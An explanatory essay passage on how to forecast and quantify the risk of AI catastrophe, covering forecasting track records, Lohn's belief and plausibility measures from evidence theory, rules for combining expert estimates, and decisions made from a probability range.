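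Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of the risk to one in 1,000. The worried person, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. The changes show how differently the two had expected events to unfold.

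The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-1,000 risk afterwards is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's original estimate. This mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called extinction "very unlikely". However, making the numbers consistent would not guarantee that they are right.

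Hickman also values forecasts for how they change over time. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Such a rise is a useful warning for a government, but wars have many precedents and this question had an answer within weeks. The example therefore supports forecasting the events that might precede an AI catastrophe more than it supports forecasting extinction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

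They disagree more about track records. Hickman suggests that people who predict AI progress well probably understand what drives it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked this idea when 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risks, so a good short-term record doesn't yet show whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

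The results also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone who does use these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters did worse on AI. On four measures of AI progress, they had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, while the experts had given 24.6%. Four questions are too few, though, to show that the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk are more accurate.

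### Belief and plausibility

People often call their probability of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that this single number mixes up randomness and ignorance. Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, proposes reporting two other numbers, which come from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory:

- *Belief* is the weight of the evidence that something will happen.
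- *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the weight of the evidence that it won't happen from 100%.

Say you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are definitely blank. The gap comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

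An expert's view of catastrophe can be divided in the same way into evidence for, evidence against and "don't know", which add up to 100%. Belief is the evidence for, and plausibility is the evidence for plus the "don't know". Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for by the total evidence for and against.

Very different views can give the same probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts 25% of their weight on catastrophe, 75% against it and none on "don't know" has a probability of 25%. So does someone who puts 0.1% on catastrophe, 0.3% against it and 99.6% on "don't know". But the plausibility of catastrophe, which is all the weight not placed against it, is 25% for the first person and 99.7% for the second.

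Lohn therefore uses "plausible" differently from Uuk and colleagues, who used it to grade evidence in favour of a claim. In Lohn's sense, a catastrophe is 100% plausible when we know nothing about it.

### Combining two experts

In Lohn's example, Expert A is 15% certain that there will be a catastrophe and 85% certain that there won't. Expert B's figures are 20% and 80%. An analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, so multiplies their figures by 0.3 and moves the remaining 70% to "don't know".

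The analyst then multiplies every part of A's view by every part of B's:

| | B: catastrophe (6%) | B: no catastrophe (24%) | B: don't know (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (4.5%) | 0.27% for | 1.08% conflict | 3.15% for |
| A: no catastrophe (25.5%) | 1.53% conflict | 6.12% against | 17.85% against |
| A: don't know (70%) | 4.2% for | 16.8% against | 49% don't know |

If one expert doesn't know, the other's evidence decides the result. The totals are 7.6% for, 40.8% against, 49% "don't know" and 2.6% conflict. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and scales the rest up to 100%, which gives a belief of 7.8% and a plausibility of 58%. *Yager's rule* adds the conflict to "don't know" instead, and gives 7.6% and 59%.

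The choice of rule matters much more when experts contradict each other. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that the next disaster will be a cyberattack, another is 99% sure it will be an engineered virus, and both give the remaining 1% to a power failure. Under Dempster's rule, a power failure becomes certain, because it is the only cause both experts consider possible. Yager's rule assigns almost all the weight to "don't know", which seems more sensible. Lohn acknowledges that such paradoxes are an important shortcoming and that no rule is best in every case.

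Both rules also assume that the experts contribute independent evidence. In the worked example, the combined belief of 7.8% is higher than either expert's figure (4.5% and 6%) because the analyst has added B's evidence to A's. If both experts had read the same articles, Lohn would use a method similar to averaging, which gives a belief of 5.2% and a plausibility of 75%.

Treating shared evidence as independent can make the result look far too precise. One expert with B's adjusted figures gives a range from 6% to 76%. Combining identical figures from ten experts by Dempster's rule gives a range from about 6% to 11%. If all ten had relied on the same few studies, the narrower range would be unjustified. AI researchers share much of their evidence, so an analyst would need to know what each expert had read before choosing a rule to combine their figures.

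### Decisions based on a range

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a precaution would certainly prevent it. If the true probability lies between 7.8% and 58%, the expected loss is between $7.8 billion and $58 billion. Anywhere in that range, the precaution is worth buying if it costs $5 billion but not if it costs $80 billion. If it costs $20 billion, the answer depends on how cautious the decision-maker wants to be about the unknown part. Lohn's formula gives a single probability of 16% for the combined example, which makes the expected loss $16 billion. A decision-maker who used only that figure would reject the $20 billion precaution without seeing that they had a choice.

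This calculation treats belief and plausibility as the lowest and highest possible probabilities. Lohn warns that they can't always be read that way when experts conflict. The range also depends on how reliable the analyst considers the experts. If the analyst rated both 60% reliable instead of 30%, the range would shrink to 11–28%, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI. Lohn accepts that belief and plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, so Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification applies to these measures too.

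The numbers can at least help to show what people disagree about. In one study, a group of sceptics put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief in extinction, 0.05%. The sceptics might have 49.95% against and 50% "don't know", while the concerned group had 0.15% against and 99.8% "don't know". They would then disagree only about how good the evidence for safety is, and more research on that evidence would be the best way to bring them closer to agreement. The study's questions couldn't show whether this was the case, so Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side as well as how likely a catastrophe is.

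A range for the risk doesn't show how much a policy would change it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of single probabilities and recommends forecasts that compare outcomes under different decisions. Even separate ranges with and without the policy may not show its effect. If the risk were between 8% and 58% without the policy and between 5% and 50% with it, the policy could greatly reduce the risk, do nothing or even increase it. Much of the uncertainty would be common to both ranges, so experts might be able to estimate the policy's effect more precisely than either total, but an analyst would have to ask them about that effect directly.
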